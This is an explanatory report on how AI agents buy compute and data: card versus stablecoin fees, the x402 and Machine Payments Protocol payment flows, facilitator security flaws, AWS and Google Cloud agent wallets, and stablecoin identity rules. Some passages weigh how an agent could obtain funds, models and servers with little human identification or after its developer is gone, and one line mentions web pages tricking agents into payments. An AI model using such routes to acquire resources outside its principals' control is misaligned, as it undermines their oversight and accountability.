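The second term is enormous when *x* is small and almost disappears when *x* is large. Checkout Page gives Stripe's price for stablecoin payments as 1.5%, with no fixed part, so that share stays the same at any size:

| Charge | Card fee | Card fee as a share of the charge | Stablecoin fee at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.30 | about 3,000% | $0.00015 |
| $0.50 | $0.31 | 63% | $0.0075 |
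| $10 | $0.59 | 5.9% | $0.15 |
| $14.29 | $0.71 | 5.0% | $0.21 |
| $100 | $3.20 | 3.2% | $1.50 |

A seller would pay about 30 cents in fees to collect one cent for a model call. Stripe doesn't allow charges below $0.50, for ordinary card payments or for agents' payments, and says the minimum is meant to stop the fee from exceeding the charge.

If the agent's principal instead buys $10 of credit in advance, the seller pays one 59-cent fee, or 0.059 cents for each of the 1,000 one-cent calls the credit covers. The fee falls to 5% if the principal buys about $14 of credit at a time, because the fixed 30 cents then adds about 2.1% to the 2.9% rate. Even a small team running a coding agent could easily use that much credit.

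Fees are higher for foreign cards. NerdWallet's *Stripe Fees* lists the price for an international card as 4.4% plus 30 cents, so a payment must be at least $50 for the fee to be 5% or less. Stripe charges another 1% to convert currency, which keeps the fee above 5% for a payment of any size. Large sellers can negotiate lower prices, so these figures describe small and medium-sized sellers better than major cloud companies.

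Fixed fees therefore rule out cards for isolated payments of a few cents, but not for compute that a seller bills in bulk. Most compute that agents use today comes from sellers they use repeatedly, so prepaid credit or a monthly bill is usually enough. Prepaid credit works poorly with sellers an agent uses only once. An agent that needed one cent's worth of data from each of 20 unfamiliar sellers might have to buy $200 of credit to use 20 cents of it. The principal could avoid this by buying credit from a reseller that covers all 20, if one exists.

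Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* attributes 30 years of failed micropayments to human psychology, since people don't like deciding whether each article or song is worth a few cents. Agents don't have this reluctance, so they remove one obstacle. But Forrester's explanation seems incomplete, because a seller would lose 29 cents on a one-cent card payment whether the buyer was a person or an agent.

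Buyers may prefer larger bills anyway. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Push CFOs to Rethink Business Payments* says a company might not want 60,000 tiny charges in its accounts, though it may want detailed records of what its agents used. At one cent each, 60,000 separate card payments would cost the seller about $18,000 in fees to collect $600. A single $600 bill would cost $17.70 in fees, and the seller could still attach a list of all 60,000 calls.

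### Permission or money

PYMNTS argues that agents need permission to spend rather than money of their own, and a lent card gives them that permission. If a company runs 1,000 agents and puts $100 in a wallet for each, it has $100,000 spread over 1,000 wallets, much of it idle and all of it exposed to theft. If the company gives out spending permissions instead, the cash stays in one account until an agent buys something. The company can also withdraw a permission without having to recover any money.

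On this view, the valuable product is the system that grants the permissions, whichever rail carries the payment. PYMNTS's *Permission, Not Payments, Will Shape the Agentic Commerce Revolution* goes further and argues that existing payment rails already work for agents. They do work for a $50 top-up, but card fees rule out a one-cent purchase by card.

Fireblocks sells crypto infrastructure to companies, and its *Enterprise agentic payments wallet layer* argues that agents need to make thousands of payments in the middle of a task, some worth a fraction of a cent. It objects that on older payment systems a person has to start each transfer, and a second person often has to approve it. This is true of many corporate bank transfers, but agents can use Mercury's cards without asking. The argument about the size of the payments is stronger. Fireblocks agrees that agents should spend within limits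 that humans set, and it wants budget caps, expiry dates and lists of approved sellers.

An agent that pays by card depends on someone's permission. Every card payment requires a cardholder whom a bank has identified, and compute sellers often also require an account in the principal's name. Card payments through the Machine Payments Protocol can remove the need for an account with the seller, but they still require a principal's card. If the bank freezes the card or the principal stops paying the bill, the agent can no longer buy anything.

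People who want agents to earn and spend independently see this dependence on the cardholder as a serious limitation, but for a bank or a seller with an unpaid bill, it is a large part of the appeal. A company's coding agent loses very little by depending on the company's card, because it already works for the company. The arrangement fails for an agent meant to keep running after its developer has gone.

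## Paying per request with x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) let an AI agent pay for a single web request without opening an account with the seller. Both rely on a neglected feature of the web. A server begins each reply with a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page it can't find. The web's designers reserved code 402 for "Payment Required" but never standardised its use. Under both protocols, the seller answers an unpaid request with a 402 and a price, and the agent sends the request again with a payment attached.

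Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. The non-profit Linux Foundation took over its management in early April 2026, according to ForkLog, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services help develop it. Stripe and Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Stablecoin payments under either protocol avoid the fixed card fee that makes one-cent purchases impractical, and they don't need a cardholder.

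The x402 promotional sheet *Seamless AI Payments, One Line of Code* advertises agent payments with "no signups or approvals required". The agent doesn't have to sign up, but whether someone can still withhold approval depends largely on the facilitator, a service that checks the agent's signed payment and submits it to the blockchain for the seller.

### One model call through x402

Suppose an agent has USDC in a wallet on Base and wants one call to a model, for which the seller charges a fixed $0.01. This calls for x402's "exact" scheme, in which the buyer authorises exactly the advertised price. Going by x402's *Facilitator*, a page of the protocol's documentation, the purchase works like this:

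1. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies with a 402 and a list of ways to pay. Each entry gives the scheme, network, amount, token, recipient's address and a time limit.
3. The agent's software picks an entry it supports and signs an authorisation for the payment.
4. The agent sends the request again, with the signed authorisation in a header (a labelled line that accompanies a web request).
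5. The server passes the authorisation to the facilitator, which checks it.
6. If the authorisation is valid, the server runs the model.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
8. The server sends the agent the model's answer and a receipt.

The sample reply in x402's *Payment Schemes* has an amount of "1000" and a time limit of 60 seconds. USDC amounts are in millionths of a dollar, so 1000 is a tenth of a cent, and the one-cent call would be 10000. According to documentation from PayAI, which runs a facilitator, the receipt shows whether the payment succeeded, along with the transaction ID, the network and the payer's address.

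In step 3, the agent normally signs an authorisation under EIP-3009, a technical standard that USDC supports. It lets a token's owner approve a transfer by signing a message, which somebody else can then submit. x402's *Exact* lists it as the default method on Ethereum-type networks where the token supports it. The message has six fields:

| Field | Content in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
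| from | The agent's wallet address | Says whose money will move |
| to | The seller's address, copied from the 402 reply | Stops anyone from redirecting the payment |
| value | 10000, meaning $0.01 | Fixes the amount |
| validAfter | A time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Stops anyone from submitting the payment too early |
| validBefore | A later time, perhaps a minute or two away | Makes an unused authorisation expire |
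| nonce | A long random number | Stops anyone from using the authorisation twice |

The USDC contract, the blockchain program that keeps the token's balances, records every nonce a wallet has used and rejects any transfer that reuses one. An agent that wants a second one-cent call has to sign a new message with a new nonce. The signature also covers the token and the network, so nobody can use an authorisation for USDC on Base for another token or on another network.

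x402's *Exact Scheme*, part of the specification, lists seven checks for the facilitator. It confirms that the signature is valid, that the wallet holds enough money and that the authorised amount covers the price. It then checks the time window, the nonce, and the token and network. Finally, it simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through.

The facilitator never holds the agent's money, and it can't raise the amount or change the recipient without invalidating the signature. It also pays the network's fee, so the agent needs only USDC, not the network's own currency. A seller can do the facilitator's job itself if it runs the necessary blockchain software.

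### What the payment proves

A valid signature from an ordinary wallet proves that the signer controlled the wallet's private key, but not whether the signer was the agent, its developer or a thief who had copied the key. None of the six fields identifies a person, and an address that a program generated a minute ago can pass the same seven checks as one that a company has used for years.

The proof is weaker if the wallet is itself a program on the blockchain, because the program's own rules determine which signatures it accepts. A valid payment then shows only that the signature met those rules.

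The payment also doesn't prove that the seller delivered anything. The authorisation doesn't record the model, the prompt or the answer. The blockchain shows that one cent moved between two addresses, but an agent needs its own copies of the request and reply to show what it bought. Zhang and colleagues count this gap between payment and service among the main unsolved problems of agent payments. They raise a related problem with authorisation, because an agent's signature is valid even if a malicious web page tricked the agent into buying something.

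### Charging for actual use

A fixed price suits a weather lookup better than a model call, whose cost depends on how much text the model generates. For such calls, x402's "upto" scheme lets the agent authorise a maximum and the seller charge for what the agent used.

Suppose a seller charges $2 per million tokens that its model reads and $10 per million that it writes. (Tokens in this sense are pieces of words, unrelated to payment tokens.) The agent sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and limits the answer to 4,800. The most the call can cost is

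1,000 × $0.000002 + 4,800 × $0.00001 = $0.002 + $0.048 = $0.05.

The agent signs an authorization for up to $0.05, which the facilitator checks before the model starts. The model writes an answer of only 1,000 tokens, so the call costs $0.002 + $0.010 = $0.012. The server reports this cost to the facilitator, which transfers $0.012 to the seller. The other $0.038 stays in the agent's wallet.

EIP-3009 can't do this, because it transfers exactly the amount in the signed message. "Upto" instead uses Permit2, a contract from the crypto exchange Uniswap that can move any amount up to a signed limit. The wallet's owner may have to approve Permit2 once before using it. Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* restricts "upto" to Ethereum-compatible networks. As with "exact", each authorisation has a nonce and a deadline. In the version of the software that pkgstats' *@okxweb3/x402-evm* describes, the signature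 also specifies the only facilitator that can settle the payment.

The weakness of "upto" is that the seller measures usage. If a dishonest seller reported 4,800 tokens after writing 1,000, it could collect the full five cents and the signature would still be valid. The agent could count the tokens in the answer and avoid that seller in future, but it couldn't count any hidden reasoning the seller also charged for. Base advises sellers to decide, before they offer the service, how failures, timeouts and unfinished work will affect the charge.

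### The Machine Payments Protocol

MPP follows the same pattern of request, price and payment, but it isn't tied to blockchains. Ryan, Moxey and colleagues at Tempo and Stripe set out the protocol's core in *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (2026). The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The September 2026 version is not yet a standard and expires in March 2027.

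The seller's 402 reply contains a "challenge" with its own identifier, the payment method, the type of payment the seller wants, and details such as the amount, currency and recipient. The server must link the identifier to these terms, for example by storing them in a database or by computing the identifier from them with a secret key. The server can then detect if an agent changes $0.05 to $0.01 before sending the challenge back.

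The agent replies with a "credential" containing a copy of the challenge and proof of payment, such as a signature for a stablecoin payment. The agent can also include an identifier for the payer, though the draft doesn't require one. After a successful payment, the server should return a receipt with the payment method, the time and a reference such as a transaction number.

MPP can tie a payment to a request more closely than an EIP-3009 authorisation does. The seller can put a digest (a short fingerprint of the request's content) in the challenge, so a payment for one prompt won't work for a different prompt. The digest doesn't cover the answer, so it doesn't prove delivery either.

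An agent can also list the payment methods it supports in order of preference, such as a stablecoin session first and a card payment second, so the seller can leave out options the agent can't use. *Agentic Payments*, by Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, says software built for MPP can pay existing x402 sellers without modification.

#### Sessions

In a session, the agent deposits money once and pays for many requests from the deposit. Zhang and colleagues describe the general method, which they associate with Tempo. The two sides exchange signed updates off the blockchain and later settle the total in one transaction. The x402 documentation describes a similar scheme called "batch settlement", in which a contract holds the deposit and the agent signs a voucher for each request.

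Suppose an agent deposits $5 and makes calls that cost $0.002 each. The voucher for each call covers the total owed so far, so the first lets the seller claim $0.002 and the second $0.004. After 1,000 calls, the seller redeems only the latest voucher, for $2, and the other $3 of the deposit still belongs to the agent. The blockchain records a few transactions instead of 1,000.

A session resembles prepaid credit, but the seller can claim only what the agent has already signed for, even if the seller stops responding. Sessions are a poor fit for one-off purchases because the agent must make a separate deposit for each seller.

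#### Cards

For card payments, MPP uses Stripe's shared payment tokens, the restricted card credentials from Kaliski's demonstration. The agent puts a token in its MPP credential, and the seller charges the card through Stripe.

### Comparing the two

| | x402 | MPP with a stablecoin | MPP with a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on a $0.01 call | About 0.17 cents to the network, which the facilitator may absorb | 1.5% of the charge at Stripe's standard price | No such payment, since Stripe's minimum is $0.50 |
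| Delay | A blockchain confirmation for each call, unless the seller batches them | A confirmation for a single payment, very little within a session | Card approval, usually within seconds |
| Refunds | Only if the seller sends money back | Only if the seller sends money back | Seller's refund or cardholder's dispute |
| Identity | Wallet address | Wallet address and an optional payer identifier | A card whose issuer knows the cardholder, and an optional payer identifier |

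The figure for x402's network fees comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, a study of x402's security. They counted about 119.7 million successful payments on Base and Solana, a rival blockchain network, for which the facilitators paid about $202,000 in fees. That is roughly

$202,000 / 119.7 million ≈ $0.0017 per payment.

A cost of about 0.17 cents per payment is far below a 30-cent card fee, but it is 17% of the price of a one-cent call and more than the whole price of a call that costs a tenth of a cent. Some facilitators charge for their service and others absorb the cost, which would come to about $1.70 for a thousand payments and $1,700 for a million. It therefore makes more sense to pay for very cheap calls in batches or sessions.

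Payment delay matters most for quick requests. Base adds a block about every two seconds. A wait of that length is short next to a model call that takes 20 seconds, but it is 20 times as long as a data lookup that takes a tenth of a second. Cloudflare says MPP's sessions have "sub-millisecond latency". This must refer to the payment check alone, because sending a request across the internet normally takes much longer than a millisecond.

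Refunds depend more on the payment method than on the protocol. A confirmed stablecoin transfer is final under both x402 and MPP, although the seller can send the money back in a new transfer. MPP's draft defines a response for requests where the payment is valid but the seller's policy denies access. It doesn't include a refund procedure, which would depend on the payment method and the seller.

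MPP can carry more information about identity, but only if the agent supplies it. The draft recommends a decentralised identifier, a format that can point to a public record about its holder. In the draft's example, the identifier is made from a public key, so the seller learns no more than it would from a wallet address. Under the draft, sellers must not require a user account for payment, but they can ask the agent to log in before they quote a price. The agent can send login details and a payment in the same request.

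### Paying without getting an answer

Under x402, the agent pays before it receives the answer. In the one-cent example, the facilitator settles the payment in step 7 and the server replies in step 8. If the server crashes between those steps, or its owner is dishonest, the agent has paid for nothing and can't recover the money through a chargeback.

The seller takes a risk too, because it runs the model before the money arrives. If the agent empties its wallet in the meantime, the transfer fails and the seller has done the work for free. Settling before running the model would protect the seller but leave the agent exposed for longer.

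Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, propose a way to make payment and delivery happen together. The seller runs its service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The agent's side uses a "vault", a service in another TEE that manages its payments. After the agent has locked up a deposit, a purchase works roughly like this:

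1. The vault sets aside the price of the call and sends the seller the request.
2. The seller's TEE runs the program and picks a secret number, *t*. It encrypts the answer using *t* and computes *T = tG*, just as a wallet computes its public key, so nobody can practically work out *t* from *T*.
3. The TEE sends the vault the encrypted answer, *T* and an unfinished signature, *ŝ*. The vault checks that *ŝ* matches *T* and signs its own side of the payment.
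4. The seller needs a finished signature to collect the money on the blockchain, and it can make one only by adding the secret: *s = ŝ + t*. Once *s* is public, the vault computes *t = s − ŝ* and decrypts the answer.

The seller therefore can't collect the money without revealing what the vault needs in order to read the answer. Normally the seller sends *t* to the vault, and the two sides settle many calls together later. The blockchain is a fallback if one of them stops cooperating.

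The whole exchange took 340 to 370 milliseconds on average in tests with a simulated service that took 200 milliseconds. Li and colleagues estimate that 100 calls would cost $95.02 in network fees under x402 and $3.35 under A402. They assume one transfer per call on Ethereum's main network, at about $0.94 each. Most x402 payments run on Base and Solana, where 100 transfers cost about 17 cents, going by Wang and colleagues' figures. A402 would presumably save money on those networks too, but far less. x402's batch settlement also removes much of the cost of separate transfers.

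A402's stronger advantage is that it links payment to delivery, but the seller must move its service into a TEE, and both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that extract secrets by observing the chip from outside, such as by measuring its timing. The TEE also proves only that the approved program ran, so a seller whose model gives a wrong answer still gets paid.

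An agent probably doesn't need A402 for a one-cent call, because it loses at most a cent to a dishonest seller and can stop buying there. A402 would be more useful for a $50 computing job, where one failure costs much more and the agent may not be able to check the result easily.

### Getting answers without paying

Wang and colleagues studied the opposite problem, among others. They wrote eight security rules and tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. They found 49 violations, and every facilitator broke at least one rule. More than half of the violations occurred because facilitators didn't reject payments that were worthless or bound to fail, or didn't check payments again before submitting them. These violations mostly cost the facilitator money, because it pays the network fee whether or not a transfer succeeds.

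Some of the flaws let a buyer get several answers for one payment. A buyer can sign one authorisation for $0.01 and attach it to ten requests at once. The facilitator approves all ten because nobody has used the nonce yet. Only one transfer can succeed, so a seller that sends its answers after approval, without waiting for the transfer, gives away nine of them. One of Coinbase's software kits for sellers sent answers this early.

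An agent could also exploit the expiry time of a payment authorisation. The facilitators accepted authorisations with as little as three to seven seconds left. An agent could request a long answer with an authorisation that expired in eight seconds, and the seller might finish the work too late to collect payment. A careful seller would withhold the answer, but it would still have paid for the computing. Sellers can protect themselves by requiring authorisations that last longer than the model is likely to need.

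The most serious flaw affected one of the busiest facilitators. An attacker could hide instructions in the data for setting up a new wallet, and the facilitator would carry them out with its own key. The researchers used this to make the facilitator approve a transfer of its own tokens, but took none.

Wang and colleagues counted 31 vulnerabilities, 12 of which let users get answers without paying. They demonstrated two of those 12 from start to finish and rated the other ten as high risk, partly because they didn't want to harm real sellers. They reported the problems to 14 of the 15 operators in January 2026. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami, a smaller operator, had confirmed six vulnerabilities between them and fixed some.

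Public records can't show how often people used these tricks. About 2% of attempted x402 payments on Base failed between October and December 2025, and in 56% of those failures someone had already used or cancelled the authorisation. Just 57 addresses submitted these repeats. An automated attack could produce this pattern, but so could faulty software that kept retrying. The USDC contract correctly rejected each repeat, so no money moved twice. Any loss fell on the facilitator that paid the fee and on sellers that had already sent their answers.

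x402 describes a similar problem on Solana, where a facilitator could report success several times for one payment. The protocol's software now remembers recent payments for 120 seconds and rejects duplicates, but a seller that settles payments itself has to add its own protection.

MPP's draft addresses the trick with simultaneous requests by requiring the server to allow at most one payment and one delivery per credential, however many requests use it. The rule is sound, but sellers still have to implement it correctly. x402's nonces were also sound, but software released answers before the nonce could block reuse of the payment.

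### Can a facilitator refuse an agent?

Paying with x402 requires fewer permissions than using a bank account or card, because an agent with a funded wallet doesn't have to apply to anyone before its first purchase. But in practice most payments pass through a facilitator, which can reject or delay a valid payment.

According to Base's *Charge for an API*, Coinbase's facilitator checks payments against US sanctions rules and runs "know your transaction" checks, which generally look for links between a wallet and known crimes. It also requires the seller to have an API key. The process therefore still involves approval, although the agent never has to request it.

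Unlike a bank's identity check, this screening can clear a new wallet with no suspicious history without anyone learning who controls it. Coinbase could refuse an anonymous agent because its money came from a sanctioned address, but anonymity alone wouldn't be grounds for refusal under the checks that Base describes.

Coinbase's decisions matter because so many sellers use its facilitator. Wang and colleagues, whose measurements focus on October to December 2025, cite a count of 77.17 million transactions for it from the tracking site x402scan. It handled about half of the transactions and about two-thirds of the value across the 15 facilitators they list. Of the 53,576 seller servers in their data, only 3,629 (6.77%) used more than one facilitator.

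Wang and colleagues see "strong structural lock-in" in these figures. This seems too strong, because the figures show that most servers used only one facilitator, not that they were unable to switch. The protocol lets a seller point its software at a different facilitator, and Circle and Polygon both run alternatives. In this data, a server is also defined as an address that received payments, so a company could use a different facilitator for each of its addresses and appear as several single-facilitator servers.

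However, the seller chooses the facilitator, not the agent. If Coinbase rejected an agent's wallet, the agent could make the same purchase through Circle only if the seller offered that option. A seller would have little reason to add a second facilitator for a one-cent sale to a stranger. The agent could try other sellers, but if most of them used Coinbase, it might be rejected across much of the market. A Coinbase outage would have a similar effect on every agent until sellers switched facilitators.

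Sellers that want to avoid this can arrange a second facilitator in advance or settle payments themselves. They still have to obey US sanctions if they are US companies, as do US facilitators, so other US companies will probably also reject a wallet that Coinbase rejects because of sanctions. Circle can also freeze USDC at a particular address, whichever facilitator submits the payment.

An agent still keeps more control than it would with a bank account or a card. A facilitator that rejects a payment can't take the money in the wallet, so the agent can spend it with any seller that accepts it without going through that facilitator.

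## Agent wallets at Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud

An agent needs a funded wallet and software that can handle a 402 reply before it can pay through x402 or MPP. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a service for this called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments. AWS began a preview on 7 May 2026, according to its *Agents that transact* (2026), and made the service generally available on 18 August. The wallets come from Coinbase or from Privy, a wallet company that Stripe bought in 2025.

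Agents can use the service to buy data, web content and compute from other companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* gives the example of SpreadX, a customer whose AI product pays for each model call separately through BlockRun, which forwards the calls to different models. The full release also added MPP and x402's "upto" scheme for calls without a fixed price.

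### Who holds the account, the money and the keys

The developer opens the AWS account. The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) requires customers to have a valid email address and form of payment, and to be legally able to make contracts. An AI agent can't meet the last requirement because it isn't a legal person. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, even if they didn't authorise it.

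The money belongs to the end user, the person the agent buys things for. A developer testing an agent may also be its end user, but a travel company's agent could have thousands, each with a separate wallet. The user puts USDC in the wallet and then gives the agent permission to spend it. With Coinbase, this permission lasts 7, 30, 60 or 90 days. With Privy, it lasts until the user revokes it, according to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*.

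AWS describes the wallets as self-custodial. Its *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* states that the end user, not AWS or the developer, holds the keys. This is only partly convincing, because the same post says the wallet provider holds the keys for the user. Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also says developers can use the credentials they have stored with AWS to send money from the wallet without going through the agent, though presumably only while the user's permission lasts.

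The user can withdraw the money or revoke the permission at any time, which gives them more control than a customer has over prepaid credit. But a user who grants permission has to trust the developer as well as the agent.

AWS says that it provides no regulated financial services and that the money never passes through it. This probably helps AWS under Klungness and colleagues' control test for money transmission, although AWS still checks each payment against a limit and can refuse to have it signed.

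### One purchase, from account to answer

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a model call for $0.10, using a Coinbase wallet. Going by AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start* and the funding instructions, these are the points at which someone has identified a human or company:

| Step | Who has been identified |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer opens an AWS account. | AWS has the developer's email address and form of payment. If it is a card, a bank has normally identified the holder. |
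| 2. The developer links a Coinbase account and subscribes to Coinbase's wallets through AWS. | Coinbase now has an account holder too. |
| 3. The developer's software creates a wallet for the user. | The wallet is tied to the user's email address, which may reveal very little. |
| 4. The user puts $20 into the wallet. | If the user pays by card or bank transfer, a bank has identified them. If they send USDC from another wallet, perhaps nobody has. |
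| 5. The user lets the agent sign payments for 30 days. | The user has to log in, but nobody learns a new name. |
| 6. The developer's software opens a payment session with a limit of $5 and 60 minutes. | The session belongs to the developer's AWS account. |
| 7. The agent requests the model call and receives a 402. AWS checks the price, and Coinbase's systems sign and settle the payment. | Coinbase can screen the wallet's address. The payment gives the seller only that address. |
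| 8. The seller sends the answer, and $4.90 of the session's limit remains. | AWS's records link the payment to the developer's account. |

The developer is therefore a known customer of two companies before the agent spends anything. The user may be known only by an email address, especially if they fund the wallet with USDC they already hold. AWS also asks for less identification than a bank does, since its customer agreement doesn't require a birth date or passport.

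AWS publishes instructions that let a coding agent such as Claude Code create everything the service needs, but they leave two steps to people. The developer has to link the Coinbase account, and the user has to fund the wallet and authorise the agent on a web page, because Coinbase deliberately provides no API for either action. An agent that could operate a browser and read the user's email might be able to complete the user's step, but it would still need money for the wallet and somebody's AWS account.

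The seller normally chooses the facilitator in x402, but Coinbase says its own facilitator settles every payment made through its AWS connection. If so, the agent depends on Coinbase for its wallet, signature and settlement. A developer could avoid this by using Privy instead.

### Spending limits outside the model

A payment session has an expiry time and, if the developer sets one, a maximum amount. AWS checks each price against the remaining budget before it requests a signature. The check runs in ordinary software outside the AI model, so a malicious web page can't cause the agent to raise its own limit. If signing fails, AWS restores the amount to the session's budget.

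AWS also separates the permission to set up sessions from the permission to make payments. With its recommended settings, a program that can raise a budget can't spend from it. This resembles Mercury's rule that an agent can't raise the limit on its own card.

But the limit applies to one session, not to the wallet. If a wallet holds *B* dollars and the developer's software opens *n* sessions with a limit of *L* dollars each, the most the agent can spend is

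min(*B*, *nL*).

A faulty agent running ten $5 sessions a day could empty a $200 wallet in four days without exceeding a limit. The user's best protection is to keep little money in the wallet.

The limit also doesn't control who gets paid. Privy notes that AgentCore has no list of approved recipients, so a dishonest seller could take a session's whole budget in one payment. AWS recommends offering paid services through a separate gateway, where the developer can set rules about which services the agent may use. That helps if the agent has no other way to make payments.

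AWS's *Prerequisites for AgentCore payments* warns that anyone who obtained the developer's Privy wallet credentials could move money outside AWS's budget checks and audit records. AWS therefore stores the credentials where the agent can't read them and recommends replacing them every 90 days.

### What AWS records

Once the developer turns on logging, AWS records each payment's amount, currency and recipient address, and the session's remaining budget. It also records the developer's AWS account number, according to AWS's *Observability with Amazon CloudWatch*. Unlike a blockchain address, the account number identifies a customer whom AWS can contact and bill.

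The agent's name appears in the payment records only if the developer's software supplies it, and it could be any label. The payment fields don't include the prompt or the answer, but AWS can show payments on the same timeline as the agent's model calls and other actions, which a developer could use to work out why the agent bought something. The records go to the developer's account, so a user who suspected the developer of overspending would have to ask the developer for them or look up the wallet's transfers on the blockchain.

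### Paying the Amazon bill

Agents can use AgentCore payments to pay other sellers, but not to pay their Amazon bills in USDC. AWS's service terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, describe a service that carries messages between an agent, a wallet provider and "third-party sellers". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* lists uses such as buying market data, model calls and temporary storage, but not paying AWS. An article from the crypto exchange MEXC (2026) said that AWS "just gave AI agents the ability to pay their own bills", which is true only of charges from other sellers.

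AWS bills its customers monthly, using the payment methods it supports. The customer agreement doesn't name those methods, so it alone doesn't rule out stablecoins, but the AgentCore documentation describes no way to pay AWS from an agent's wallet. Even Coinbase's charges for the wallet go onto the developer's AWS bill. A person could sell the wallet's USDC for dollars and use them to pay the bill, but AWS would then receive an ordinary payment from its customer.

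An agent that runs on AWS could have $1,000 in its wallet and still stop working because the developer's card had expired. AWS can suspend an account for non-payment as soon as it gives notice. The agent could keep buying model calls from other companies only if its own software were still running somewhere.

In June 2026, BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026) reported that AWS was connecting x402 to its website delivery service, CloudFront, and its web firewall. Websites that use these services can charge visiting agents. The agent pays the website, not AWS, and AWS bills the website separately.

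### Google Cloud through Pay.sh

The Solana Foundation, which supports the Solana blockchain, released Pay.sh about a week before AWS's preview, according to The Block's *AWS taps Coinbase and Stripe to power USDC payments for AI agents* (2026). Pay.sh sells agents access to Google's own services, so it comes closer to letting them buy from a large cloud company than AWS's service, which helps them spend money elsewhere.

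The software developer Tom Wang, in *Pay.sh Lets AI Agents Pay Google Cloud in USDC*, describes it as a joint launch with Google Cloud. Pay.sh runs a proxy, a server that receives the agent's request and passes it on to Google. The proxy can answer with a 402, take USDC on Solana through x402 or MPP, and then return Google's answer. Wang names three Google services:

- **Gemini**, Google's family of AI models.
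- **BigQuery**, a database service for analysing large amounts of data.
- **Vertex AI**, a platform for building and running AI models.

Google's ordinary customers can also use Vertex AI to train models on rented machines. Wang describes payment per call, which suits a model prompt or a database query much better than a training job that runs for days.

An agent apparently doesn't need its own Google Cloud account. Wang writes that there is no enterprise contract, monthly invoice or minimum spend, and that a Solana wallet signs the payment. Some of those wallets are custodial, so the custodian may know who the user is even if Google doesn't.

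Google's contractual customer is less clear. Wang writes that Google "has agreed to take stablecoin payments natively", which would make Google the seller. The Block calls Pay.sh the Solana Foundation's product for giving agents access to Google Cloud. A proxy could be used whether Google sells to agents directly or through a reseller. In the second case, the proxy's operator could hold an ordinary Google Cloud account, collect USDC from agents and pay Google's bill in dollars. The operator would then be Google's identified customer and the agents' seller.

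Under the reseller arrangement, if an agent used Gemini to write fraudulent emails, Google could hold the account's owner responsible or close the account, which would cut off every agent that used it. If Google sold directly to wallets, it might have only an address to block, and the agent could return with a new one.

Wang also lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among more than 50 outside services available through Pay.sh, but both are coding agents and seem more likely to buy services through Pay.sh than to sell them. Wang further claims that Pay.sh handles every call to the three Google services, which can't be right, because Google's existing customers call them directly and pay by invoice or card.

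### Single calls and whole machines

Smaller sellers of compute also take stablecoins. Hyperbolic, a GPU provider, sells inference (running a trained model to get an answer) through x402, according to The Block's *What is Coinbase's x402 protocol?* (2026). The agent pays for each call instead of renting the GPU. BlockRun sells model calls the same way, and AWS says developers who use BlockRun don't have to manage keys and subscriptions with individual model companies. BlockRun presumably has its own accounts with those companies, so they can still identify their customer.

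Some sellers that cater to agents still require an account. ModelsLab, which sells access to AI models, gives an agent its own access token, but a human must add money through a Stripe checkout page. In its documentation's example, the agent asks for a payment link, a person pays $25, and the agent can then use the credit.

An agent can look for sellers in Coinbase's Bazaar, a catalogue of more than 23,000 x402 services. Coinbase reviews some of them by hand and ranks those higher, but it doesn't guarantee that any service works or gives correct answers. The catalogue's size is therefore a poor measure of how much reliable compute an agent could buy.

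All of these examples involve single calls rather than whole machines, but payment isn't the obstacle to renting a machine. A seller could charge $2 for an hour on a GPU and return login details after an x402 payment. Renting it for a week would take 168 payments and cost $336, plus about 29 cents in fees at the average network fee that Wang, Yang and colleagues found.

The greater difficulty is what a stranger might do with a rented machine. A company that sells model calls runs its own model and can refuse a harmful prompt, but one that rents out machines lets customers run almost anything, including software that sends spam or attacks other computers. The complaints will go to the company, so it has good reason to want customers it can contact, even where the law doesn't require this.

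Besides model calls, an agent needs a computer to run the software that sends its requests, stores its files and signs its payments. A small, cheap server without a GPU could be enough, but if the seller requires an account, a person or company has to open it. An agent that pays for every model call from its own wallet can therefore still depend on someone else's card to pay for its server.

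## The proposed US identity rule for stablecoin issuers

An AI agent can create a wallet without giving a name, but the money in it is usually USDC, which a regulated company issues. The GENIUS Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2025, requires each licensed issuer of payment stablecoins to have a customer identification program (CIP), as banks do. On 22 June 2026, five federal agencies proposed what this program should contain, in FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026).

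If Circle becomes a licensed issuer, it would have to identify anyone who buys USDC from it or redeems USDC with it, but not an agent that receives USDC from someone else and spends it.

### The present rules

FinCEN currently regulates stablecoin issuers as money transmitters, which are firms that take money, or a substitute for it, from one person and pass it to another. Crypto exchanges generally come under the same rules. Money transmitters don't have to follow the CIP checklist that applies to banks, but they must have procedures for verifying who their customers are.

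A money transmitter must also collect identifying information, and sometimes verify it, for any transfer above $3,000. For cash transactions above $10,000, it must verify and record the customer's identity. Agents don't handle cash, and few need to buy $3,000 of compute in a single payment. The $3,000 threshold applies to each transfer separately, so an agent could pay separately for 300,000 one-cent model calls, or $3,000 in total, without reaching it.

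Large US exchanges normally check every customer's identity at sign-up, regardless of transfer size. The $3,000 threshold therefore affects what an exchange records about a transfer more than whether it knows who the sender is.

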